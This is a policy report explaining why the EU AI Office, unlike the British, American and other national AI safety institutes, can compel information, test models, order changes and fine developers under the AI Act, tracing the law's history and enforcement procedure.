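# Why the EU's AI Office can regulate while other national AI safety institutes cannot

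## What a safety institute is and what counts as regulatory power

An AI safety institute is a government body with technical staff that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Canada, Singapore and South Korea followed within about a year. The institutes examine, for example, whether a model could help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon, and how easily a user can get round the limits the developer has built in. They test models by agreement with developers, who sometimes give them access before public release and may withdraw it.

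The European Union's AI Office does similar work, but it also supervises the developers of general-purpose AI models under the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission, acting through the Office, has been able to demand documents from those developers, evaluate their models, order changes and impose fines, none of which the six national institutes can do.

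This report compares these bodies because they do the same kind of work; their official names are a poor guide to which ones belong in the comparison. The British institute has dropped "safety" from its name, the American one has had three names in three years, and the AI Office has never been called a safety institute.

### From a British taskforce to an international network

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the British government put £100 million into a Foundation Model Taskforce. The announcement, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was as much about helping Britain build and adopt foundation models as about their dangers. The emphasis shifted over the summer, and on 7 September the government renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce, according to a later ministerial statement to the UK Parliament on plans for an international AI safety summit.

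At that summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the attending governments signed a declaration about the risks of "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as the most advanced of the day. On the second day, the British government turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute. According to *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, its first job was to set up ways to test new models before launch, so that developers would not be "marking their own homework".

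UK ministers designed the AI Safety Institute to gather information about AI. In the foreword to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), they called ChatGPT's release "a Sputnik moment for humanity", and the institute's mission was to prevent more surprises of that kind. According to the UK Parliament's website, the institute "is not a regulator itself and will not determine government regulation".

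The United States announced its own institute the same month, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency for measurement science and technical standards. Japan followed in February 2024. At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of such bodies.

Many of the names have since changed. The British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, according to the AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025). In July 2026 it broke up the institute's parent department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, as set out in the fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, according to NIST. His department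 kept it within NIST.

The US institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The name probably ends in "Super Intelligence" because a presidential order, described in Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026), told the executive branch to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence". The international network has also been renamed, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science. The word "safety" is gone from all three names, and none of the changes gave an institute legal power over developers.

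### The "first wave" and the body beside it

By autumn 2024, seven jurisdictions had something that resembled a safety institute. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) groups three of them, the British, American and Japanese institutes, as a "first wave". The process that led to the Bletchley summit influenced how all three formed, and they had four traits in common.

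- They were governmental. That brought public money and official standing, and possibly sensitive information from other agencies that a private testing group would not see.
- They were technical. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training models on human feedback, and the British one hired Geoffrey Irving, another well-known safety researcher.
- They concentrated on the safety of advanced AI and left the rest of AI policy to other parts of government.
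- They had no regulatory powers.

Araujo and colleagues also found that the institutes had three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Research was mostly practical work on how to test models and make them safer. Standards work meant writing guidelines and test procedures for others to use, such as the US institute's draft guidance on preventing the misuse of powerful models. Cooperation covered agreements with companies and other governments. For instance, the British institute tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared the results with its American counterpart. All three functions involved evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold.

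In 2024 the British, American and Japanese institutes were more alike in design than in results. Only the British institute had by then published substantial evaluation work. It had tested whether models could assist cyber-attacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways people might struggle to control, and whether prompts known as "jailbreaks" could defeat their safeguards. The American institute had $10 million, about a dozen staff and detailed plans. Japan's had said that it would do no research and development of its own, and planned to draw on tests from elsewhere.

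The AI Office fitted most of that design. It had a unit for AI safety, treated evaluations of general-purpose models as a core activity, had technical partnerships with the institutes, and represented the EU in their network. Araujo and colleagues nevertheless considered it a different kind of body from the first-wave institutes of the same period, because it was also a regulator with a "much broader and stronger mandate". They doubted that other countries should copy it. They slightly overstated its reach when they wrote that it regulates the whole AI market in the EU, because national authorities enforce most of the AI Act's rules on AI products, while the AI Office mainly oversees general-purpose models. They thought Canada and Singapore were possibly similar to the first wave but had too little information to judge, and they treated France as a separate case because its government gave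 innovation more weight. South Korea was not among the seven they considered.

Other analysts that year drew the line between institutes and regulators differently. The think tank CFG, in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, argued that the AI Office is not a safety institute. It wrote that the Commission had given the office that role after the fact, and that 104 days after its launch the office still had no chief scientist and no head for its safety unit. The British institute had published a progress report and recruited prominent researchers within 81 days. CFG also expected a regulator to find it harder to win developers' trust, and suggested that a new scientific body take over the risk assessment. Variengien and Martinet (2024), in *AI Safety Institutes*, held that the office would do an institute's work in addition to its main job as a regulator.

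CFG's point about staffing is evidence of a slow start, which doesn't disqualify a body as a safety institute. There is also a logical reason to define these bodies by their work. If the definition includes a lack of regulatory power, then safety institutes cannot regulate simply by definition, which explains nothing about the governments that created them. If they are defined by function, the AI Office belongs in the comparison, and its legal powers become something to explain.

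### Four questions to ask of every body

Regulatory power is legal authority over a developer, even if the developer would rather not cooperate. It has four parts, and it helps to consider each separately because a legislature can grant one without the others.

- Can the body compel information? If so, a developer must hand over documents such as test results or an account of how it trained a model, and breaks the law by refusing.
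- Can it compel access to a model, so that its own staff or experts it appoints can run tests? The depth of access matters too. Putting questions to a finished model from outside reveals less than examining its inner workings.
- Can it order changes, for instance that a developer add a safeguard, restrict a model or take it off the market?
- Can it penalise a developer who disobeys, usually with a fine?

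An official request does not count as regulatory power. NIST says the US institute, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is tasked with making "voluntary agreements" with developers. A presidential order of June 2026 created a further channel through the security agencies. The government uses it to ask participating developers to make certain models available for up to 30 days before trusted partners first receive them, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Officials may see a great deal this way, but a company that declines to take part breaks no law, so neither arrangement gives them the power to require access.

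The British institute is in the same position. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) wrote in November that it has no legal power to make companies share models, that it depends on their goodwill, and that its early access has come under threat. The day after that paper appeared, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists what British law lacks, including statutory powers for model access, mandatory incident reporting and a "power to stop". These gaps correspond closely to the questions about access, information and orders.

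Governments without such powers still have leverage. Araujo and colleagues thought official status had probably helped the institutes negotiate access, since companies that refused might face tougher rules later. No court will enforce this pressure, but it can work well for years, as long as companies believe tougher rules could come.

The AI Office has no regulatory powers of its own, because the law gives them to the Commission. This report counts the Commission's powers as the office's because the office is part of the Commission and carries out the supervision itself. South Korea's science ministry can also investigate companies and fine them under the country's AI Basic Act, but its powers don't count as the South Korean institute's, because the institute is a research centre and the ministry's officials do the enforcing.

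### Writing a standard and giving it legal force

Advice and regulation are easiest to confuse when it comes to technical standards. A technical standard is a written, repeatable method for doing something, such as testing a model for dangerous knowledge. Any competent group can write one, but it gains legal force only when a law attaches consequences to following or ignoring it.

Araujo and colleagues separated "developing" standards, which is working out good practice and writing it down, from "setting" them, which is turning the result into rules that people act on and that authorities can often enforce. They named the US and the EU as having the most concrete plans to set standards, but the two cases differ. In the US, NIST published its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and Japan brought its AI guidelines for business into line with it. The framework is influential, but a company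 can disregard it without breaking any law.

In the EU, the Commission can ask European standards bodies to write a harmonised standard, a technical standard that supports an EU law. Once the Commission has accepted the standard and published a reference to it in the EU's official journal, a company that follows it has a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume the company complies with the parts of the law the standard covers until someone shows otherwise. This legal effect comes from the AI Act and the Commission's decision to publish. The engineers who draft the standard have no more authority over companies than NIST's engineers do. Writing standards therefore doesn't count as a "yes" to any of the four questions.

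### The models that the EU rules cover

Two terms in the AI Act determine which developers the AI Office can regulate. The first is "general-purpose AI model", which means a model that can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. The same model may draft letters in one company's software and write computer code in another's. A program that can only look for tumours in X-rays is not a general-purpose model. Developers of general-purpose models must give the authorities technical documentation, tell companies that build on their models what those models can and cannot do, and publish a summary of the training data.

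A model with systemic risk is a general-purpose model whose capabilities or reach are so great that its failures or misuse could cause harm across society. The Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

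These are largely the models that the Bletchley governments meant by "frontier" and that the national institutes test. But "frontier" is a description in a political declaration, and a company that rejects it faces no consequences. The EU's category is a legal status, so a developer must notify the Commission when its model falls into it and can contest the classification.

### Seven bodies compared

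The table gives each body's formal position in December 2026. Actual reporting lines do not always match the formal ones. Officials at the US institute, for example, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The last four columns show what each body itself can do under law, counting the Commission's powers as the AI Office's.

| Jurisdiction | Body | Parent | Legal basis | Compel information? | Compel model access? | Order changes? | Penalise? |
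|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | AI Office | European Commission | Commission decision (2024); AI Act | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| US | CAISSI | NIST, Department of Commerce | Decision of the Commerce Secretary | No | No | No | No |
| UK | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | Government decision; no statute | No | No | No | No |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | No | No | No | No |
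| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Government decision, with money from the 2024 budget | No | No | No | No |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute, at the Digital Trust Centre | Infocomm Media Development Authority | Government designation | No | No | No | No |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Government decision (2024); AI Basic Act | No | No | No | No |

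## How EU law produced a regulator

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two and a half years before Britain and the United States announced the first safety institutes. While those governments were setting up bodies to test advanced models, EU legislators were close to agreeing binding rules for the same models and needed a body to enforce them. That job went to the AI Office. Testing became part of its work because it can't check whether a developer has dealt with a model's risks without some idea of what the model can do.

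### A law about products

Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation in 2019, shortly before she became Commission president. The *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the Commission's proposal, also cites requests for legislation from the European Parliament and from the European Council, where the EU's national leaders meet. Parliament had even attached a draft regulation to a resolution in October 2020.

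In these early demands, national leaders asked for action on AI systems that were opaque, biased or unpredictable, mainly to protect people's rights. The demands had little to do with the models that safety institutes now test. The Commission responded by proposing a form of product-safety law. In the EU, the maker of a toy or a lift has to show that the product meets safety requirements before selling it, and national inspectors, known as market surveillance authorities, can later take unsafe goods off the market. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) traces much of the proposal's wording to a 2008 EU decision that serves as a template for product laws. The proposal also relied on the same kind of inspectors as its main enforcers.

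The 2021 proposal sorted AI by use. It banned a few practices, such as certain kinds of social scoring by public authorities, and put heavy duties on "high-risk" uses such as screening job applicants. It required only that some other systems, including chatbots, be identified as AI. The proposal did not mention an AI Office, but it already gave national authorities the power to inspect and fine, because product-safety rules do little without someone to enforce them.

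### What Article 114 allows

The EU can legislate only where its treaties give it the power, and no treaty article covers AI safety. The AI Act is therefore based mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, harmonise national laws so that the single market works properly. The Council decides by qualified majority, so no single government can block a law. The Act also relies on Article 16, on personal data, for a few provisions such as those on face recognition by police.

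The first recital of the proposal, reproduced in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206*, follows the logic of Article 114. One set of rules would let AI products move freely across borders and stop member states from adding their own restrictions. The recital also mentions health, safety and fundamental rights, but the main legal basis was the internal market.

That legal basis favours binding law. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has held that a measure under Article 114 must actually improve the conditions of the single market. In 2000 it struck down an EU ban on tobacco advertising, which Germany had challenged, because the article gives the EU no general power to regulate. A laboratory that tested models and published the results would have struggled to meet this requirement by itself, because it would have left 27 sets of national rules unchanged.

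Still, Article 114 doesn't rule out advisory bodies. In 2004 the EU used the article's predecessor to create ENISA, a cybersecurity agency that gave advice and had no power over companies. Britain argued in court that such a body harmonised nothing, but the judges upheld the agency in 2006 because its tasks were closely tied to existing harmonising laws. The EU can also fund science from its research budget, as it does with the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house laboratory service. So a European institute without regulatory powers was legally possible. Article 114 explains why the EU's leaders used binding rules once they had decided to govern AI across the whole market, but it didn't require them to make that decision.

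### Binding rules or codes of conduct

The 2021 proposal contained no rules for general-purpose models, as the law firm CMS pointed out in 2024. Its heaviest duties depended on a system's intended purpose, meaning the use its maker had in mind, and a large language model has no single purpose. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius noticed in 2021 that a seller could get round the ban on manipulative systems by offering a general-purpose system and leaving the customer to configure it.

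National governments began to fill the gap in 2022. The Council's position of December 2022 would have extended some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems and left the Commission to work out the details. The Council adopted it six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so governments were already working on the subject before the public took an interest in it. Parliament went further in June 2023 and proposed separate duties for developers of "foundation models", its term for roughly what the final Act calls general-purpose AI models.

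In November 2023, with negotiations almost finished, France, Germany and Italy argued in a joint paper that the law should regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying models to codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. They feared that binding duties would hold back European developers, including Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany. Parliament's negotiators replied that without duties on model developers, responsibility would fall on small companies that build products on those models but can't inspect the training data or repair the models' flaws.

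Both arguments shaped the deal of 8 December 2023. It gave all developers of general-purpose models fairly light duties, mostly about documentation, and added heavier ones only for models with systemic risk. The codes became a code of practice that developers may follow to show that they meet their duties, but developers who breach those duties can be fined. Member states approved the deal unanimously on 2 February 2024, after what Munch (2024) called "fierce negotiations" in *The European Commission establishes the European Artificial Intelligence Office*.

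This was probably when the EU came closest to the arrangement other governments had. If the three governments had prevailed, developers of the most advanced models would have worked under voluntary commitments, much as they did in Britain and the United States, and an EU office for those models would have had little to enforce.

### An office to carry out the law

The idea of an AI Office came from Parliament, whose June 2023 text described an independent EU body with its own legal personality. This body would mostly advise and coordinate, while national authorities handled enforcement. Negotiators then placed it inside the Commission, according to *European Commission prepares to launch Office for AI* (2024), a blog post relaying a report by the news site Euractiv. They removed the office's independence but gave it far more power than Parliament had planned.

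The Commission set up the AI Office before the AI Act became law. Less than seven weeks after the political deal on the Act, it adopted the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*, which took effect on 21 February. The Commission said it moved quickly because preparations for carrying out the Act had to begin as soon as possible.

Under Article 2 of the decision, the office performs its main tasks "for the purposes of implementing and enforcing the forthcoming Regulation". Article 3 lists those tasks, several of which resemble the work of a safety institute. The office is to develop tools, methods and benchmarks for evaluating what general-purpose models can do, especially very large ones with systemic risks. It is also to watch for unforeseen risks and respond to alerts from a panel of scientists. But the office must also investigate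 possible breaches of the rules, including by running evaluations, so its tests of models serve both as research and as a step towards a legal case.

CFG's complaint that the office became a safety institute after the fact is therefore only partly right. The founding decision does not call the office a safety institute, but its work included testing models and studying their risks from the start, as a means of carrying out the Act. By July 2026, the OECD's *EU AI Office* (2026) listed research on AI risks among the office's main functions, alongside enforcement.

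The decision brought no new money. The Commission staffed the office by moving officials within its technology department, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG Connect), and paid for other staff and running costs from an existing digital programme. CMS reported that the office would start with 140 employees, 60 of whom already worked for the Commission, and would take over an existing directorate. Britain had given its taskforce new money, while the Commission mostly reorganised civil servants who had a law to prepare. This difference may help explain why the office was slow to hire technical staff.

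Parliament adopted the AI Act on 13 March 2024 and the Council followed on 21 May. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules applied in stages. The bans took effect in February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers over model developers in August 2026. The AI Office therefore had no more power to compel a developer in its first two and a half years than the British institute did.

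### The powers belong to the Commission

Article 3 of the AI Act defines the AI Office as a "function" of the Commission and says that every reference to the office in the Act means the Commission. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive powers to supervise and enforce the rules for developers of general-purpose models, and requires it to entrust this work to the AI Office. Article 88 also leaves the Commission free to organise itself, so the Commission could presumably rename the office or merge it with another department and keep the powers.

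The AI Office is part of DG Connect and has no legal personality, unlike an EU agency, which can own property, sign contracts and be sued in its own name. Its title is slightly misleading, since according to a footnote in the founding decision it is not a "European Office" as the EU's financial rules use that term. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, explain that the office supports and advises the Commission and issues no binding decisions. The Commission makes any decision to fine a developer, and a developer who objects has to sue the Commission in the EU courts.

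CMS compared the arrangement to competition policy, where one department of the Commission investigates companies and the Commission as a whole decides on penalties. Novelli and colleagues warned that outsiders may find it hard to tell how the office shaped a decision, which could make the decision harder to challenge. The arrangement also leaves the people who supervise developers answerable to politicians with other aims, such as good trade relations and a strong European AI industry. The founding decision gives the office itself one of those aims by requiring it to promote the use of AI as well as police it.

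### Why not 27 national authorities

The 2021 proposal relied on national inspectors, and for most AI products the Act still does. For general-purpose models, legislators chose central supervision, explaining in *Recital 162* that it would make the best use of expertise and "synergies" at EU level. Few people can run demanding tests on an advanced model, and developers pay them well. It would have been wasteful for 27 national authorities to compete for these specialists to examine the same dozen or so companies, and the authorities could have reached different conclusions about the same model.

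The EU had also recently seen problems with national enforcement of its privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Under the GDPR, the authority in the country where a company has its main European base takes the lead in cross-border cases. For Google, Meta, Apple and several others that country is Ireland, and authorities elsewhere complained for years that the Irish regulator was slow and lenient. When it proposed to fine WhatsApp between €30 million and €50 million, its counterparts objected through a dispute procedure, and the final fine in 2021 was €225 million. OpenAI and Anthropic also serve European customers through Irish companies, so a similar rule for AI models could have sent much of the work to Ireland again.

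Novelli and colleagues treat the Irish experience as a warning for the parts of the AI Act that national authorities enforce. Data-protection authorities can at least settle disputes by a binding vote in their joint board, whereas the AI Act's equivalent, a board of member-state representatives, can only advise and coordinate. It is harder to establish how much this history influenced the choice of regulator for general-purpose models, because Recital 162 does not mention data protection. The best evidence comes from another law that passed through the same institutions at about the same time.

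The Digital Services Act (DSA) covers online platforms. Under the Commission's 2020 proposal, the regulator in a large platform's home country would have acted first against it. National governments changed this in 2021, partly to avoid another bottleneck in Ireland. The Commission now has exclusive power to enforce the extra duties, such as assessing and reducing "systemic risks", that apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million users in the EU. The EU treats general-purpose AI models in much the same way. A legal category defined by scale and risk covers a small group of very large companies, and the Commission supervises them.

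The Commission also had decades of enforcement experience. It has investigated cartels and fined companies directly since the 1960s, and can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking competition law. Legislators had this kind of experience in mind when they drafted the AI Act. In Recital 148 they called for "central expertise" at EU level and referred to synergies with structures built for the EU-level enforcement of other laws. NIST, the US institute's parent, had no such enforcement experience.

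### Why not an agency

The EU could have assigned supervision to a body outside the Commission. Novelli and colleagues describe three possible designs: a unit inside the Commission, a separate agency, or a mixture of the two. They preferred the mixture because they thought it was the most likely to cope with shocks. An agency would have had its own director and legal personality, and more distance from the Commission's politics.

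Lawyers often attribute the absence of such agencies to a 1958 judgment. The High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, a forerunner of the Commission, had let two bodies in Brussels run a scheme that subsidised scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged the levy it had to pay. The Court of Justice ruled that an institution may delegate clearly defined executive tasks, subject to supervision, but not broad discretion to make policy. The treaties divide responsibility among the EU's institutions, and delegating such discretion would upset that division.

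The Commission may have to decide whether an AI model poses a systemic risk even though it falls below the computing threshold, or whether a developer's safeguards are good enough. These decisions require considerable judgement. If an agency made them instead, a developer could argue that Parliament and the Council had delegated more than the treaties allow.

The EU has still created agencies that regulate companies despite the *Meroni* judgment. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which has its own legal personality, has supervised credit rating agencies directly since 2011. It can demand documents, inspect offices, impose fines and withdraw a firm's registration. Its powers fit the case law because legislators spelled them out in detail. The regulation on rating agencies lists many possible infringements and sets a range of fines for each type.

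Britain asked the Court of Justice to annul the emergency power of the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) to ban short selling, a way of betting on falling prices. The court upheld the power in 2014 because ESMA could use it only under specific conditions and after consulting others, and because judges could review its decisions. The court also accepted Article 114 as the legal basis for the power, and the AI Act relies on the same article.

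A closer parallel is the new Anti-Money Laundering Authority in Frankfurt, which the Council gave final approval in May 2024, nine days after the AI Act. The agency will directly supervise some of Europe's riskiest financial firms and be able to fine them. Its founding regulation also rests on Article 114. The EU was therefore willing and legally able to create an agency with enforcement powers in the same month that it put AI models under the Commission.

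*Meroni* is therefore at most a partial explanation, and speed and existing expertise probably mattered at least as much as the case law. An AI agency would have needed narrower and more detailed powers, and nobody in 2023 knew enough about future models to write a full list of infringements in advance. It would also have needed a founding law or a long chapter in the AI Act, a budget, and a host city, and governments usually compete to host agencies. The Commission proposed the anti-money-laundering agency in July 2021, and the agency is due to begin direct supervision in 2028. The AI Office formally existed within seven weeks of the political deal.

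### What member states still supervise, and what moved in 2026

The AI Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained core, and a system, which is the product people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. In the Act as adopted in 2024, the Commission supervised general-purpose models, while national authorities supervised most systems. The AI Office could also supervise a system if the same developer had made both the system and its model.

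Each member state had until 2 August 2025 to name its national authorities and a single point of contact. *Enforcement of the AI Act* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, reported that by March 2026 the Commission's list contained contact points for only eight of the 27.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act and move more supervision to Brussels. Parliament approved the amending law on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council followed on 29 June. This law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), or AI Omnibus, is best known for postponing the rules on high-risk systems, but it also gave the AI Office exclusive responsibility for two groups of systems from 2 August 2026.

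The first category consists of systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same developer or from another company in the same corporate group. The earlier wording covered only a single developer, so a company could have argued that it didn't apply because its model and its chatbot came from different subsidiaries. The law leaves some systems in this category to national authorities. These are systems linked to products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices, systems used in critical infrastructure or the administration of justice, and certain systems that police forces, border authorities and financial institutions provide.

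The second group consists of systems that are part of a very large online platform or search engine under the DSA, or that themselves qualify as one, regardless of who developed the model. Legislators wanted the Commission to supervise such a service consistently under both laws, and they made the starting point the risk assessments and audits that platforms already carry out under the DSA.

| What needs supervision | Under the Act as adopted in 2024 | Since 2 August 2026 |
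|---|---|---|
| General-purpose AI models | Commission, through the AI Office | No change |
| Systems that run on the same developer's general-purpose model | AI Office had supervisory powers, without exclusive responsibility | AI Office alone, including where the model comes from the same corporate group, with the exceptions above |
| Systems in very large online platforms and search engines | Mostly national authorities | AI Office alone |
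| Most other systems, including most high-risk ones | National authorities | No change |
| Systems that EU institutions use | European Data Protection Supervisor | No change |

The transfer covers companies that provide these systems, but it covers organisations that use them only if they belong to the provider's corporate group. National authorities therefore still supervise how an unrelated employer uses a developer's chatbot to sort job applications, while the AI Office supervises the developer.

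National authorities also keep a role in the cases that moved to the AI Office. An authority with good reason to suspect a breach can ask the office to act, and the office must say within four months whether it will. The office must notify the national authority before it restricts a system in that country. It may also need help from local officials, and sometimes a local judge's permission, to inspect a company's premises.

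The Omnibus's new articles state that "the AI Office" may adopt decisions, open investigations and impose fines. The term still refers to the Commission because legislators left the definition in Article 3 as it was, although the new wording could suggest a change in the office's legal status.

The AI Act required member states to give their authorities enough money and skilled staff, but Novelli and colleagues noted in 2024 that it contained no such requirement for the AI Office. The Omnibus now entitles the office to "adequate resources", and its recitals call for enough permanent staff with technical expertise. How much the office receives still depends on the EU's annual budget.

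## The AI Office's powers over model developers, step by step

The Commission's powers over the developers of general-purpose AI models become more intrusive as a case goes on, but the Commission doesn't always have to use them in order. For example, it can fine a developer without testing its model, but it has to test a model before ordering the developer to reduce a systemic risk.

### Which developers have duties

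The Act's term for a developer is "provider", meaning a company that develops a general-purpose model, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. The powers apply wherever the company has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Article 54 also requires a developer outside the EU to appoint a representative inside it.

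Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training takes more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second would reach that threshold in about twelve days. The amount of computing is only a rough guide to what a model can do, but a developer can calculate it before training ends.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue in the notification that its model poses no systemic risk despite the computing involved, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as benchmark results, the number of users and the training data. Six months after a designation, the developer can ask the Commission to reconsider it.

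Much of this depends on what developers report about themselves. Three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers asked the EU in an open letter to build the capacity to check developers' claims, including those about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

Article 53 sets the duties for developers of all general-purpose models. They must provide the documentation, customer information and training-data summary mentioned earlier, and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. A developer that releases a model, including its weights (the numbers that training produces), under a free and open licence can skip the documentation and customer information unless the model has systemic risk.

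Article 55 sets out the extra duties for models with systemic risk. The developer must:

- evaluate the model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make it misbehave, and document the results
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level, including risks that come from developing the model as well as from selling or using it
- keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", along with possible remedies
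- protect the model and the hardware it runs on against theft and attack.

These duties leave room for dispute. The Act requires testing to reflect the "state of the art" and security to be "adequate", but it sets no threshold for either, and it doesn't define "without undue delay" in days. The code of practice supplies some of the missing detail. Developers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, so the Commission can't yet enforce the duties for every model in use.

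### How a case begins

Under Article 89, a software company that builds a product on a large developer's model can complain to the AI Office if it suspects, for example, that the developer never tested whether the model could help someone break into computer networks. The company has to describe the facts and explain which rule it thinks the developer broke.

A case can also start without a complaint. Article 89 allows the AI Office to monitor developers on its own initiative, including by checking whether they follow the code of practice. Under Article 88, national authorities can ask the Commission to use its powers when they need help with their own work.

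Under Article 90, the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the AI Office, can send the office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The panel has to give its reasons. The Commission must inform the AI Board, which is made up of member-state representatives, before it uses its powers to look into the matter.

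None of these routes obliges the Commission to investigate. A complainant also has few rights. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets out the procedure in detail, a complainant can comment before the Commission closes proceedings that began with its complaint. This right doesn't apply if the Commission never opens proceedings.

Article 89 gives the right to complain only to companies that build on the model. A business whose network an AI model has attacked would not qualify unless it also built on that model. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office has since launched a complaint tool alongside one for whistleblowers, and such a business may be able to use the complaint tool.

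### Requests for information

In the software company's case, the AI Office would probably begin by asking the developer for its test records. The Commission can demand the documents that Articles 53 and 55 require, and anything else it needs to assess compliance (SpringLex, *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*). It doesn't need evidence of a breach. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to obtain information it needs for its own work.

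Before sending a request, the AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, in which they can work out what documents exist. The Commission's request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. The developer must answer. Its lawyers may reply on its behalf, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading.

A developer can easily delay this stage by asking for more time, which the Commission may grant if the developer gives good reasons and the extension won't harm the investigation. A more basic problem is that the records cover only what the developer chose to measure. If it ran no tests on hacking, their absence may be enough to show a breach of Article 55, but the Commission still won't know how dangerous the model is.

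The Commission also has fewer ways to find documents than in competition cases, where its officials can search a company's offices without warning. Articles 91 to 93 give it no such power over model developers, so it has to rely on the developer to hand over the right files, and on the threat of a fine if it doesn't.

### Testing the model

Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model on either of two grounds, but must first consult the AI Board. It can check whether a developer is meeting its duties if the information the office received under Article 91 was insufficient. For models with systemic risk, it can also investigate those risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel.

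The Commission may ask for access to a model through an API, which lets outside software send the model questions and receive answers, or by other technical means, including access to source code. Access can extend to the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and tools for inspecting and changing its state while it runs, under the procedural rules adopted in July 2026. The Commission can ask for access to everything the developer's own employees can reach.

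The AI Office can even require the developer to turn off logging of the testers' activity. Otherwise the developer could see their questions and perhaps adjust the model to do better on them.

The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the testing. It can appoint members of the scientific panel directly and recruit others through an open call. When it judges an expert's independence, it has to consider any contracts with the developer, or with any other AI developer, over at least the previous 12 months. This requirement could make it harder to find suitable experts, because many of the people who know how to test advanced models have worked for the companies that make them. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) described the supply of qualified independent evaluators as thin.

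An evaluation can stall in other ways. If the AI Office relies on the first ground, the developer may argue that it already answered the question in its documents, so testing is unnecessary. The developer can also object to the Commission's choice of experts. If it refuses access, the Commission can fine it, but Article 92 gives officials no way to take a copy of the model themselves.

### Commitments and orders

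If the tests showed that the model gave intruders real help, the Commission could request measures under Article 93, and a developer that didn't comply would risk a fine.

As adopted in 2024, Article 93 lets the Commission require a developer to comply with Articles 53 and 54. If an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the developer to reduce it. It can also require the developer to restrict the model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it.

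The wording leaves an odd gap, because the part about compliance omits Article 55, which contains the main safety duties. For instance, if a developer kept poor records of its safety tests and the Commission had not evaluated the model, the Commission could fine the developer for breaching Article 55 but might need to evaluate the model before ordering better safety measures.

Withdrawing a model stops further supply, while a recall also affects customers who already have it. Both are practical if the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can cut off access for users in the EU. They are much less effective if the developer has published the weights, because it can't retrieve copies that other people have downloaded.

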